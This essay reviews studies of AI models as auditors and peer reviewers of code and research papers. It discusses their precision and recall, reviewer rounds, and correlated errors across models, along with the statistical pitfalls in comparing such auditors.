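Other benchmarks have the same problem. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) reports that 79 reference programs failed on valid inputs although an audit had accepted them as correct. One task asked for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. It gave 4 as the answer for 5, but 4! is 24, which is not divisible by 5.

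On the general programming problems, Dong found little sign that the auditor had discovered bugs the hidden tests missed. Terra flagged 20 of the 150 correct programs when Dong used it to reread them. A model extracted the specific inputs that the findings mentioned, and Dong ran both the program and the reference solution on them. The outputs differed in two cases and matched in nine, and the other nine flags gave no usable input. Matching outputs on one input do not prove a finding wrong.

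### Three to 21 rounds of review

GPT-6 Astra, the outside reviewer, needed at least three rounds to pass any of Dong's reports. Eight reports took 53 rounds in total, including 21 for the report behind the main recall figures. The second-to-last round always produced substantive findings.

In most of the later refusals, the reviewer objected to a repair made in response to the previous round. One check was supposed to protect the wording of a withdrawn claim but covered only one of its six sentences. Its replacement covered all six but cut two of them off before the words that mattered. Dong writes that a fix written to satisfy a reviewer "is itself an unreviewed claim". The number of rounds therefore does not measure how many flaws the first review missed, because later repairs introduced some of the flaws.

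The reviews changed some measurements. In one, the reviewer found that a program had loaded the wrong set of readings for one of the models, and Dong recalculated every comparison that depended on it. But the reviewer objected mostly to wording. Late in the process, many objections were to sentences that were too critical of the study, such as one that withdrew more of a claim than the evidence required.

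The auditor examined the wrong program in 384 readings, a serious mistake that every automated check missed. The checks confirmed that the program was identical in every condition, but all the conditions contained the same wrong program. The AI agent running the study noticed only when it read a rating sheet and saw a program give the right answer where it had supposedly given a wrong one.

Dong's reviewer was also at a disadvantage because each prompt included the claimed result. Dong tried to measure the effect by leaving the result out of one reviewer's prompt, and that reviewer raised six new objections to a report that had already passed. But that reviewer's files contained the result, and a seventh ordinary review might also have found new problems.

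*Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) gives better evidence that conclusions can mislead an auditor. Six AI agents handled successive steps of a simulated supply chain, and Arslan planted a fault at one of the first five steps. A separate auditor had to name the step. When none of the agents had suspected the right step, the auditor named it 4.1% of the time from the agents' reports and 60.3% of the time from the original documents. Choosing one of the five steps at random would have scored 20%.

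Arslan then deleted a single clause from the reports, the one that named the suspected step. Accuracy in those cases rose by 41.2 points. Where the agents had suggested the right step, the same deletion lowered accuracy by 14.7 points. The change in overall accuracy is therefore

41.2 × P(agents wrong) − 14.7 × P(agents right)

which is positive if the agents are wrong more than about 26% of the time. The exact figure belongs to this simulation, and the loss disappeared in a second one based on software delivery. For an adversarial audit, where the whole reason for the work is that the researchers may be mistaken, it makes sense to give the auditor the raw records first and the conclusions later.

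### Precision on real papers

Nobody knows all the flaws in a real paper, but people can check the ones an auditor reports. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues took 100 random papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Their system, AuditOwl, compares a paper's claims with its code, then makes a second, adversarial pass to remove doubtful findings. It could retrieve code for 87 of the papers and reported 609 discrepancies in them, a median of seven per paper. It rated 388 of the discrepancies as high or medium severity.

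Eleven researchers checked 120 of the findings, from 30 papers. They judged 1.7% incorrect and 10.0% either incorrect or trivial. Precision was therefore about 98%, or 90% if trivial findings count as errors, compared with the 18% calculated above for Dong's auditor.

Precision depends heavily on how common the flaws are, even if the auditor's skill stays the same, so the difference doesn't show that AuditOwl is a much better auditor. Most of the discrepancies were missing code or mismatches between the paper's description and the program. These are common, and a person can verify them by looking in two specific places, while Dong's auditor was looking for rare bugs.

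AuditOwl's recall is unknown, because the researchers judged only the discrepancies it reported. The 1.7% would be the same whether it had found 609 of 700 discrepancies or 609 of 6,000. The second pass was designed to maximise precision and may well have removed some real flaws. A discrepancy also doesn't necessarily make a result false. Only 8% of papers had code that AuditOwl could find for every result it traced, but a result whose code is missing may still be correct.

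### Planted errors and shared omissions

Another way to estimate recall on papers is to plant errors in them. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. The study did not measure false positives, so pooling the systems' results may also have increased those, as in Dong's table.

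Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. In one of Dong's studies, Terra flagged 90 of 92 programs with inserted defects, but only 33 of 110 with natural ones. The two groups came from different problems, so the comparison is rough.

*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei et al., 2026) compared eight models from different developers with the human reviewers of 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences. Individually, the models' scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as other humans' scores did. But the eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their combined reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that humans had raised.

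Correlated errors can explain why a large panel is worth so little. If n equally accurate reviewers have errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging their scores removes as much random error as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. With n = 8 and an invented correlation of 0.3, this is 8/3.1, or about 2.6. Even an unlimited number of such reviewers would be worth only 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Wei and colleagues found that the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers.

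When the models discussed the papers, their scores moved closer together, but the shared errors remained. According to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), Wei and colleagues also asked nine models to make the final decision on each paper. All nine disagreed with the conference on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read human reviews. None of six attempted remedies, including a more varied choice of models, both restored independent judgement and improved the scores.

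The human reviews are an imperfect standard, however, because two people reviewing the same paper will often raise different points, and some of those points will be wrong. The main measure of omissions also gave the models no credit for weaknesses that only they had noticed. The result is therefore good evidence that the eight AI reviewers overlook similar things, but weaker evidence about how many real flaws they miss.

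### Shared blind spots or hard questions?

If models miss the same flaws because they learned from similar data, a very different reviewer might catch them, but changing the model will help less if the flaws are hard to find. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were more correlated between models from the same developer, and also between larger and more accurate models, even from different developers.

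*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) supports the second explanation. Across 27,842 test questions, the typical agreement between models was 0.498, where 0 means no more than chance. Adjusting for the difficulty of each question left a typical correlation of −0.018. A new test with ten models did leave a small positive correlation between developers. The groups of models that tended to fail together hardly matched the groupings by developer.

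This is one reason not to expect too much from cross-family checks like the one in Bronder's honesty study. A reviewer from another developer may still be worth having, since one found Otterson's unequal starting points. But two developers' models reading the same summary are likely to miss whatever the summary leaves out. Giving the second auditor different evidence, or having it run the code, is probably a better use of effort.

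### Keeping a false alarm on the record

Auditors sometimes report faults that are not there. When Claude Haiku 4.5 read Dong's data tables, it flagged 67 of the 140 clean ones. In at least 48 of those, it made a false claim that anyone could check by opening the file, such as the wrong number of rows. Automated checks can also raise false alarms, for instance if a rule forbids something harmless.

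Researchers risk dismissing a genuine alarm in the same way as a false one. İşcan (2026) gives a rule for this in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, which tested what helps small models repair programs they had failed to write correctly in eight attempts. Showing a model only its own failed code worked worse than letting it start again. When facts from running the code were added, the model did as well as when it started again, with each method solving 26 of the 290 tasks.

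İşcan used automated checks to confirm, for example, that prompts meant to match did match. The verdicts of these checks are separate from the statistical results. If a check fails, İşcan keeps that verdict and reports any later amendment beside it. When an investigation clears a failure, the record therefore includes both the original verdict and the reasons for clearing it.

Keeping cleared alarms in the record makes it slightly harder to read, and a hasty reader may distrust a sound result because of the first verdict. But deleting them would be worse, because nobody could check whether the clearance was justified or calculate how often the checks are wrong.

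### A second look that seemed to help

Studies that compare auditors also need auditing. *We Fixed the Scorer First* tested whether AI reviewers find more planted defects if they look at the code a second time. Kwon planted defects in eight pieces of code and ran each method three times on each, for 24 runs per method. Reviewers who looked once found the defect in 14 runs, while reviewers who looked twice, without seeing each other's lists, found it in 22. A standard test that treats the 24 runs as independent gives p = 0.017.

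Like Otterson's mutants, the runs were not independent. In 21 of the 32 combinations of method and code, the reviewers found the defect in every run or in none.

Kwon therefore repeated the analysis, treating each piece of code as one observation. Looking twice did better on five of the eight pieces and equally well on the other three. Five differences in the same direction give p = 0.0625, as they did in Otterson's corrected comparison. Analyzing by piece of code also raised p from 0.019 to 0.109 in a comparison with an external review tool.

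The raw counts suggest that the second look did very little. The first look used identical prompts in both methods, but it found the defect in 14 runs with one and 20 with the other. That difference accounts for six of the eight extra successes. The second look added the other two, both on the same piece of code. In a third version of the method, where reviewers saw each other's lists, the second look added three, again on that piece of code. It never lost a defect that the first look had found, so it may be a harmless precaution. Kwon estimates that testing whether it is more than that would require 12 to 25 pieces of code, and that more runs on the same eight would not be enough.
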